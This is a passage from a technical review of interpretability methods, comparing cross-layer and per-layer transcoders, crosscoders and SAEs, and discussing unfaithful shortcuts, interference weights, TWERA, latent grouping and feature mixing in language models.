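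Under the joined norm, which CLTs normally use, the shortcut has a lower sparsity penalty than keeping the intermediate step. Summing the norms instead only makes the two penalties equal. Lange and colleagues considered this change the most promising one to try next, although it made little difference to the spread of active latents in Hansen's experiment on Qwen 3.

A likely reason is that the tanh in Hansen's penalty levels off at 1. If we multiply the norms in the table by 2 and apply tanh to each latent, the penalty is about 1.00 for the single latent with either norm, and about 1.96 for the pair. The penalty is then nearly a count of active latents, so it favours the shortcut with either norm. Hansen also saw a wider range of decoder norms, but neither result shows whether the CLT skipped fewer steps.

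### Inputs outside the table

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table is unusually easy with only sixteen possible combinations of inputs. If the network had ten pairs of inputs instead of two, 1,024 combinations would make the expression true. Replacing a single neuron in layer 1 would then take 1,024 latents, one for each combination. Language models have vastly more possible inputs than that, so a CLT may have to represent their intermediate steps. But CLTs for language models can have millions of latents, and a shortcut only has to work on text that occurs often in training.

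One commenter suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table fails such a test. With a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and therefore i = 1. In the table, only the latent for the input (1, −1, 1, 1) is active. Its activation is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 2, which gives the correct value of e but leaves i at 0. A per-layer transcoder that had learned the real second step would compute i = 1 from the value e = 2 in the stream.

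The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would reveal the difference. The commenter's criterion may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model will fail on unfamiliar text, but not for someone who wants to know whether it calculated an answer or recalled it, because both can give the same answer.

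### More active latents in early layers

If CLTs for language models take such shortcuts, their early layers should have more active latents than later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by training transcoders with 10,000 latents per layer on 100 million tokens of text, aiming for about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same activations had similar numbers of active latents at every layer, so the activations alone probably don't cause the imbalance.

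But a perfectly faithful CLT could look the same. Suppose the model has 10 features at layer 0 that every later layer amplifies, and each layer also computes 3 features that no other layer repeats. Per-layer transcoders need 13 active latents at every layer. A CLT needs 13 at layer 0 and only 3 at each later layer, because the layer-0 latents for the 10 amplified features can also supply the later amplification. Layer 0 then has more than four times as many active latents as any other layer, even though the CLT hasn't skipped anything.

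Other CLTs don't have this peak at layer 0. In the 2025 joint replication (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others), one group found that the number of active latents generally rose with depth and fell sharply only in the last few layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They allowed 360 active latents per token and let training divide them among the layers. Layer 16 received the most, averaging 14.4, and most layers from 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14. A CLT trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed total also peaked at layer 16.

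The middle layers of Qwen3-8B are the hardest to rebuild, which explains most of this pattern. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of latents at each layer correlated at 0.85 with that layer's reconstruction error in a CLT forced to use 10 latents at every layer. The first and last layers deviate from this relationship in the direction that Lange and colleagues predict. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it is easy to rebuild, and layer 36 received only 0.9 because latents from earlier layers already supply part of its output. So early latents help rebuild later layers in this model too, but the imbalance is much milder than in GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues did not train per-layer transcoders for comparison.

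Lange and colleagues also examined which layers contribute to the output in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They ran dozens of prompts, including memorised passages, sentences they had written and text from the internet, and added up each layer's positive contributions to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. With the CLT, almost all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

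This result has the same ambiguity. If a Copenhagen latent at layer 1 also does the amplifying for layers 2 to 4, the graph attributes all of it to layer 1, whereas per-layer transcoders would divide it among the four layers. But if a model computes useful features in its middle layers, some latents there should still contribute to the output, and it is surprising that the CLT had so few.

The replacement score, on which CLTs do clearly better, can't settle the question because shorter paths raise it. Suppose every latent, and the output itself, gets 20% of its input from error terms. With one latent between the prompt and the output, 0.8² = 64% of the influence traces back to the prompt. With three latents in a row, the share is 0.8⁴ = 41%. A CLT that skipped two real steps would therefore score higher than one that included them.

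### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, which accompanies much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised this phrase and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with published per-layer transcoders and with a published cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and got two different explanations.

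The per-layer transcoders have two important groups of latents in late layers. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs in any kind of text and promotes more present-tense verbs. Together they produce "sell". Some inputs to the first group come directly from words specific to the licence, which may be where the memorisation happens. In this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

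The CLT also had latents that promote "sell", but most of their input came directly from latents in layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular words or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the latents for verb lists. In this account, the model has memorised the passage and uses hardly any grammar.

The latents for verb lists seem to correspond to something in the model. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When the researchers steered against two of these latents, at layers 22 and 25, the model continued the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention changed present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" in a licence the researchers had made up, so these two latents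 can't be part of a memory of one licence.

The intervention pushed the model in the opposite direction instead of only removing the latents' contribution, so it is better evidence that the model can control verb forms this way than that doing so is necessary for reciting the licence. If the memorised path is strong enough by itself, removing the verb latents might change nothing. Setting them to zero and checking whether "sell" remains the top prediction would be a fairer test of the two accounts.

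The two dictionaries also came from different teams. One commenter objected that the CLT might merely have missed a latent in this case, which differences in size or training could explain just as well as a general bias towards early layers could. Lange and colleagues replied that they expect the sparsity penalty to cause missing middle-layer features, and that they were preparing more cases. They concede that nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, so the CLT may be right and the extra steps in the per-layer transcoders may be artifacts.

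### Per-layer transcoders can invent mechanisms too

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, describes how an ordinary transcoder can go wrong. The model to be explained computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned nearly the same neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples one fixed point p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional latent that is active on p and writes all of p at once, and the latents for the first three numbers were no longer active on p. The model processes p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised p even though the model had not.

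Sparsity is again the cause, because the real computation needs three active latents on p and the memorised version needs only one. The memorising latents appeared only when the data contained a repeated point and the training loss penalised active latents. Language datasets contain many repeated passages, such as the MIT licence. Per-layer transcoders could make a similar saving in the XOR example. Using a latent for each combination of inputs would reduce the average number active in layer 0 from 1 to 0.75, but the transcoders still couldn't skip layer 1.

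Olah expects that a per-layer transcoder can depart only so far from the model, because it has to give the right result after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. This argument is weaker for CLTs. The XOR CLT also gave the right output at both layers, but it could calculate the second output from the original inputs without using the first.

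Small changes to the input can reveal a memorised point. Suppose the latent for p is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its activation to the first three places. On p, it gives the correct output (1, 1, 1). If x₁ drops to 0.9, the model's output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian is the table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. The memorising latent disappeared, although some other latents were still slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly for language models, since neurons in superposition also have small responses unrelated to the feature being computed.

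*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared Jacobians in real language models. It found that many latents in 13 published transcoders were close copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same encoder and decoder directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half of all latent activations. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's, while the other latents matched the MLP block's Jacobian poorly.

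The copies were also much more stable across training runs. In dictionaries with a million latents, about 10,500 of the 11,500 copies had a close match in a second run, compared with about 1% of the other latents. When a CLT lacks a latent that a per-layer transcoder has, the per-layer transcoder isn't necessarily right. In the MIT licence example, it would help to check whether the two verb latents at layers 22 and 25 match neurons in those layers.

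### Cutting the handoff between layers

Neither dictionary can serve as the standard for the other, so both have to be tested against the model itself. Lange and colleagues propose removing a feature from a later layer's input while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the XOR network, this means removing e, f, g and h from layer 1's input. Layer 1 then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 for every network input, so i is never true. The CLT calculates i directly from a, b, c and d, which haven't changed, so it still predicts i = 1 on the four inputs where i was originally true.

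Ordinary ablations are less informative here because completely removing an early feature from the stream changes the output whether the path has one step or five. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. Such an experiment can confirm that a latent affects the output, but a CLT that skips intermediate steps will often pass it too.

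Lange and colleagues say that the handoff test distinguishes a real sequence of steps from several layers computing the same feature. Amplification complicates this, because a layer that amplifies a feature has to read it first.

| What the later layer does | Its output without the handoff |
|---|---|
| Computes the same feature from the original input | Unchanged |
| Amplifies the earlier feature | Loses the amplification |
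| Computes a new feature from the earlier one | Loses the new feature |

The second and third cases both fail the test, but a CLT that merges layers is misleading only in the third. To tell them apart, Lange and colleagues suggest comparing the direction of the feature the later layer reads with the direction it writes, and counting a separate step if the two are at right angles. But crosscoder experiments by Lindsey and colleagues suggested that MLP blocks relay many features along a new direction without changing their meaning, so a researcher would also have to check whether the two directions are active on different tokens.

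Lange and colleagues ran the test only in the XOR network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, the experimenter must first find the direction to remove, probably with one of the dictionaries in dispute. Removing one latent at a time may also have little effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most single ablations of CLT latents had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had an effect when ablated. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the latents, so a handoff test should remove groups of related ones.

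In the closest existing evidence at scale, perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the effects of changes about equally well. If CLTs skipped many important steps that per-layer transcoders capture, they would probably do clearly worse. However, an average over many changes can still hide individual cases such as the verb latents.

### Limiting how far a latent can write

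Another proposal is to let each latent write only to its own layer and the next few, which would also make CLTs much smaller. In an 80-layer model, letting latents write at most five layers ahead would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 465. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath had already listed a limited range as an open question in 2025, mainly as a way to save computation.

Lange and colleagues suggest a limit of five layers as an example but haven't trained a CLT with one. They expect a limit to prevent the worst shortcuts, such as the one from layer 0 to the prediction of "sell", but not to remove the incentive for shortcuts. The two steps of the XOR circuit are in adjacent layers, so even a limit of one layer ahead would allow the shortcut in that circuit. A limit could also reduce accuracy. When Lindsey and colleagues widened the window of a crosscoder, its loss changed steadily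 with no obvious best size, so perhaps no range would keep most of the benefit of merging.

Another constraint is to require the same number of active latents at every layer. With 10 active latents per layer, Zhuo and colleagues' CLT left 27.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.1% when training could divide the same total freely among layers. The average replacement score fell from 0.62 to 0.58. These losses are small, but the constraint doesn't guarantee that the latents in the middle layers represent real steps. A latent at layer 0 can still write the final result directly, while the required latents at later layers make minor corrections.

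## Do pairwise questions return among learned features?

A dictionary lists latents but doesn't show how they work together. To find out, researchers still have to compare latents in pairs, as they did with neurons and with the latents of separate SAEs. The benefit of training the dictionary depends on how many pairs are left to compare and how easy they are to interpret.

### How many pairs remain

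A crosscoder with 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs of latents (24,576²/2). Twelve SAEs of that size, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, have 43.5 billion. With L layers, the SAEs together have L times as many latents as the crosscoder, so they have L² times as many pairs (144 times as many for GPT-2 small).

If the crosscoder needs k times as many latents as a single SAE, the saving falls to (L/k)².

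| Dictionary for 12 layers | Latents | Pairs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 SAEs | 294,912 | 43.5 billion | 1 |
| Crosscoder, k = 1 | 24,576 | 302 million | 144 |
| Crosscoder, k = 3 | 73,728 | 2.7 billion | 16 |
| Crosscoder, k = 12 | 294,912 | 43.5 billion | 1 |
| CLT with 24,576 latents per layer | 294,912 | 43.5 billion | 1 |

In the 18-layer experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, crosscoders had a lower loss than SAEs with the same total number of latents, so crosscoders with k below 18 could have matched the SAEs' loss. A CLT reduces the number of pairs only if it needs fewer latents than the dictionaries it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs need far fewer latents in total than per-layer transcoders to perform equally well. Halving the number of latents would leave a quarter of the pairs.

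Two crosscoder latents can also interact differently at each layer, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer. Describing all 302 million pairs at 12 layers therefore takes 3.6 billion numbers, as many as there are pairs within the layers of the 12 SAEs. That is a 12-fold reduction from counting all pairs within and between the SAEs' layers, compared with a 144-fold reduction if each crosscoder pair needed only one number.

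With any of these dictionaries, only a small number of latent pairs are active on a single token. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million latents and therefore 50 trillion pairs, but on average only 88 latents are active on a token, making 3,828 pairs. Attribution graphs take advantage of this by covering one prompt at a time. The number of pairs becomes large again when researchers want to describe how latents are connected across all text.

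### Large weights between latents that are never active together

In a CLT, a latent's direct influence on a later one is its activation times a virtual weight, Ameisen and colleagues' term for a fixed product of decoder and encoder vectors. A table of these weights would seem to describe the connections between latents without using text or correlations.

However, many of these weights are accidental. There are far more latents than dimensions in the residual stream, so most latents overlap slightly. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04. Among 10 million random directions, the largest dot product with a given encoder vector would be about 0.19, nearly as large as the real influence of 0.2 in the place-name example.

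Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such accidental connections interference weights. In one of their small networks, the input features formed two sets of 100, and features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a connection between two features that never occur together doesn't affect the training loss, so training doesn't remove it.

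Ameisen and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the 18-layer model. They checked the connections of 1,000 latents from their addition graphs on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together on text outside the sample, but the size of a weight is a poor guide to whether the model uses that connection.

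### Weighting by co-activation

To filter out these connections, Ameisen and colleagues went back to co-activation. Let i be the earlier latent, j the later one, a their activations and V the virtual weight from i to j. With E for an average over tokens, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V × E[aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0]

This is the average direct influence of i on j through the residual stream, counting only tokens where j is active. Weak activations often have several meanings, so the researchers also used a version that gives more weight to tokens where j is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

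TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Suppose latent j promotes the names of games. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, it has activation 4 on ten tokens about games and activation 1 on ten unrelated tokens. A board-game latent has activation 2 on eight of the ten game tokens, and a tax-law latent has activation 2 on four of the unrelated ones. Neither of these two latents is active on any other token where j is active.

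| Earlier latent | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.016 = 0.0048 | 0.3 × 0.064/0.05 = 0.38 |
| Tax law | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0072 | 0.9 × 0.008/0.05 = 0.14 |

The tax-law latent ranks first by virtual weight and by ERA, but the board-game latent ranks first by TWERA, because j is only weakly active when the tax-law latent is active. If the tax-law latent and j were never active together, the ERA and TWERA between them would both be 0.

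The factor that TWERA adds contains the covariance of the two latents:

E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] = E[aᵢ] + covariance / E[aⱼ]

In the Estonian example, both means and the covariance are 1, so the factor is 1 + 1/1 = 2. Computing TWERA for every pair requires the same running totals Σab as a table of correlations.

It also brings back some of the same difficulties. Two latents that respond to a persistent feature are often active together, so even a tiny virtual weight between them can get a high TWERA. For example, a virtual weight of 0.02 with a co-activation factor of 20 gives a TWERA of 0.40, slightly above the board-game latent's. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA and conclude that the adjustment does more than remove interference.

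Inhibition causes the opposite error. If one latent reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is 0 even if the negative weight between them is strong. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA depends on the dataset used to count co-activations as well as on the weights.

Restricting the analysis to one kind of text avoids some of this. For two-digit additions, Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts, and used the virtual weights between them without adjustment. Most of the connections then made sense. For example, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 latents were prominent on these problems, or about 4.3 million pairs. This method still uses activations to decide which latents to compare, but it doesn't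 need a co-activation count for each pair.

### How much interference can be removed

The direct way to identify an interference weight is to set it to zero and see whether the model's loss rises. Doing this for every weight takes about one test per pair of latents. Olah and colleagues expect that dictionaries may eventually need billions of latents, which would make this impossible, so they treat measures such as TWERA as less compute-intensive substitutes to try out in small networks.

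*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used their toy model to compare several ways of ranking the weights. For each ranking, it kept only the highest-ranked weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. A method that learned the ranking by training did best, and the network had a lower loss with some weights set to zero than it did originally. The other methods, including TWERA, had trouble with the interference weights.

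*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and possible next tokens. When the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

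The study measures how much each weight changes the model's output, and describes ERA and TWERA as rough versions of this measure. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But keeping 30% leaves about 99 million weights, 34 times as many as the model has parameters. Harmful weights also remained among the ones with large effects. Filtering therefore removes most pairs but leaves far too many to examine by hand. The model has only one layer, so the study doesn't show what share of connections between latents in different layers would remain after filtering.

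### Grouping similar latents

Researchers also have to decide which latents belong together. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three latents for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The model was forming an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and they combined the three latents into a "supernode".

A CLT merges many copies of a feature from different layers, but it can still split one feature into several latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the CLT grew, so adding latents to reduce the reconstruction error can leave more latents to group.

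They grouped latents by hand, using whichever similarity mattered for the prompt: the contexts where the latents were active, the tokens they promoted or their connections in the graph. They also tried clustering by decoder vectors and by graph connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. Annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a newer software library for CLTs, has tools for defining clusters by hand and intervening on them.

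*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates the grouping for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, though the method also works with latents. For each prompt, it calculates how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their inputs and of their outputs, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. Neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects therefore go into separate groups.

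With 16 clusters, 0.1% of pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the clusters were not clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are more distinct, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64.

The method still depends on co-occurrence, because it averages the similarity over prompts whose graphs contain both neurons and sets it to 0 if there are none. Two latents that promote "during" in different contexts would get no direct link, although researchers want to group such latents.

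*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) relies on co-activation more directly. A language model writes prompts related to the original one, and the method groups latents by their activations across these prompts. Deng and colleagues formed components in a similar way from a single prompt, but the additional prompts can separate latents that are active together only by chance.

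Pairwise comparison may not be necessary. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model short descriptions of the latents in a graph and asked it to group them. They used per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and a small graph cost about five cents. They tested whether another model call could pick out, from ten candidates, a latent that belonged to a given group. It succeeded for 81% of the automatic groups made from the 50 most influential latents, compared with 67% of groups made by people.

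This test favours the automatic groups because it uses the same kind of descriptions that the language model used to form them. People may have grouped latents by their role in the graph instead. When the test used text examples, the automatic and human groups scored about the same.

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In 97 of them, the pipeline found a group for the state or country. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying it raised that probability, so these groups affect the answers. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known calculation steps. The pipeline relies on a judgment about meaning instead of pairwise measurement, and does not use which layer a latent is in or how latents influence one another.

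### Interactions inside a crosscoder

We can know which latents belong together without knowing how they interact in an MLP block. Suppose one latent contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −2. Together they give an input of 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Separately, they would produce outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The first latent's effect therefore depends on whether the second is active.

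*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this by finding the latent that contributes most to each neuron on each token. The interaction of this dominant latent i with another latent j at neuron k is

I(i, j) = (‖wₖ‖ / N) × |uⱼ(mₖ · dⱼ)|

The vector wₖ holds the neuron's output weights to the residual stream, and N adjusts for the size of the stream. The last part is j's contribution to the neuron's input, which is j's activation uⱼ times the dot product of the neuron's input weights mₖ and j's decoder vector dⱼ. In the example above, this contribution has size 2, so if ‖wₖ‖/N is 0.05, the interaction is 0.1.

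The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so its value can be positive even when the two latents don't interact. If they contributed 3 and 2, the neuron would output 5, the sum of their separate effects, but the formula would still give 0.1. The researchers compared it with Shapley-Taylor indices, which measure interactions more precisely but take much longer to compute, and found that both gave similar results in ablations.

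A crosscoder with 1,536 latents was trained on activations from 17 points before and after the attention and MLP blocks of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. On average, the dominant latent accounted for only 30% of the total size of the latents' contributions to a neuron's input.

The researchers then added a penalty during training on the contributions of all latents other than the dominant one. This raised the dominant latent's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. They also tested keeping only each neuron's dominant latent in the second layer. This preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered with the standard crosscoder, and 63% with a moderate penalty.

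One latent per token may still not have been enough, because different neurons can have different dominant latents, and all the active latents may therefore contribute to the block's output. A stronger penalty halved the performance recovered by the full reconstruction in that layer.

The penalty changes only the dictionary, so fewer interactions do not necessarily mean that the model's features interact less. For example, separate latents for "red" and "car" interact if they affect the same neuron, and merging them into one "red car" latent removes that interaction. Automatic descriptions fitted the latents about equally well with and without the penalty, but this does not rule out merging, because a "red car" latent would also be easy to describe. In a small network that adds numbers by combining sine and cosine components in each neuron, reconstruction broke down once the dominant share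 went above 60%. A penalty can therefore hide only some of the interactions that a computation depends on.

The researchers also used the measure to cluster the 1,536 latents by their interactions. Many of the 73 clusters had a clear theme. Given examples from a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Ranking individual pairs of latents has some of the same problems as correlation tables. In the standard crosscoder, the eight strongest pairs all included the same latent, which responds to conflict and plot twists. The researchers used 10,000 tokens and averaged each pair's interaction only over the tokens where it occurred, so a pair that interacted once could outrank one that interacted often. With 20 latents active per token, the sample contains about 1.9 million co-activations, which is fewer than two on average for each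 of the 1.2 million pairs.

A more serious limitation is that the crosscoder captured little of the model in late layers. Replacing an MLP block's contribution with the reconstruction recovered more than 90% of the block's effect on the loss in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. When the reconstruction misses most of a block's effect, we can learn little about that block from interactions between latents.

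The measure also leaves out attention. An attention score depends on the activations at both the query position and the key position, so each head has a separate coefficient for every ordered pair of latents, one from each position. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, a crosscoder with 24,576 latents would have 87 billion such coefficients, about twice the number of pairs between the latents of 12 SAEs. In an example from the TinyStories model, only a few of the coefficients were large, so it may be possible to ignore most of them.

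### Correlated features can mix during training

The pairs discussed so far are pairs of trained latents, but correlations between the model's features can also affect what the latents come to represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with five artificial features in a 20-dimensional space. The features' directions were at right angles to one another, and each feature was active on 40% of examples, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with one another.

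An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents mixed in a negative part of the first feature instead.

A simplified case shows why the loss rewards this. Suppose the SAE has no active latent to spare for feature 0. Feature 1 is active on 40% of examples. Feature 0 is active on 70% of those examples and on 20% of the rest, or 40% overall, always with strength 1. If latent 1 represents only feature 1, the best the SAE can do is to guess 0.4 for feature 0 on every example, using its constant offset. The average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the offset is 0.2 and latent 1 adds another 0.5 along feature 0's direction, the guess is 0.7 when feature 1 is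 active and 0.2 otherwise. The error falls to

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.18

The SAE reconstructs the data better, but latent 1 no longer represents a single feature. If feature 0 were instead active on 10% of examples with feature 1 and 60% of those without it, latent 1 would get a component of −0.5.

A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were active at a time on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct features had 4.88. Comparing dictionaries by their error at the same L0 would therefore favour the wrong one. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, though many latents were still correct.

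Language models have no known list of correct features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents were best at classifying text when the L0 was around 200, but many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. To detect mixing, they averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. This average tends to be higher when latents share parts of the same features. Each of their SAEs with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs to compare.

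They tested only SAEs, and there seems to be no comparable experiment with crosscoders. The same thing could easily happen with crosscoders, because they also minimise squared error with a limited number of active latents. The limit may even be tighter, since the same few active latents have to reconstruct several layers, which may contain more distinct features than a single layer.

Mixing of this kind could produce the crosscoder latents imagined earlier that combine a city feature at one layer with a country feature at a later one. With separate SAEs, the city and the country could appear as two latents in a table of correlations, but the crosscoder would represent both with a single latent, leaving no pair to examine. Training crosscoders with different L0s on artificial data with known features at two layers would show whether this happens.

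### Why the remaining pairs may be easier to study

Supporters of learned dictionaries can accept that pairs remain and still argue that pairs of latents are better to study than pairs of neurons. A crosscoder can have far fewer pairs, and its latents are usually easier to interpret. In the addition circuit, for example, a connection from a latent for 6 + 9 to one for answers ending in 5 suggests a specific step that researchers can test.

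The weights also help to predict the results of such tests. In their ablations on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the model's output changed. A latent's influence on the output over all paths in the graph predicted the change best, followed by its direct influence and then its activation alone. Tracing influence through the weights therefore helps in choosing which latents to ablate.

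Causal tests can be run on features matched by correlation as well as on learned cross-layer dictionaries. Balcells and colleagues, for example, ablated SAE latents that they had matched by correlation. The results can also depend on how researchers group the latents. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of a group that promotes a word with A as its second letter, and the output barely changed. This group had only one latent, while a similar group for D had six. The intervention had an effect when they made it five times as strong.

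The comparison with activation strength also leaves out co-activation between pairs. A more direct test would rank the same pairs of latents by correlation, virtual weight and TWERA, then check which ranking best predicts how much ablating the earlier latent changes the later one.
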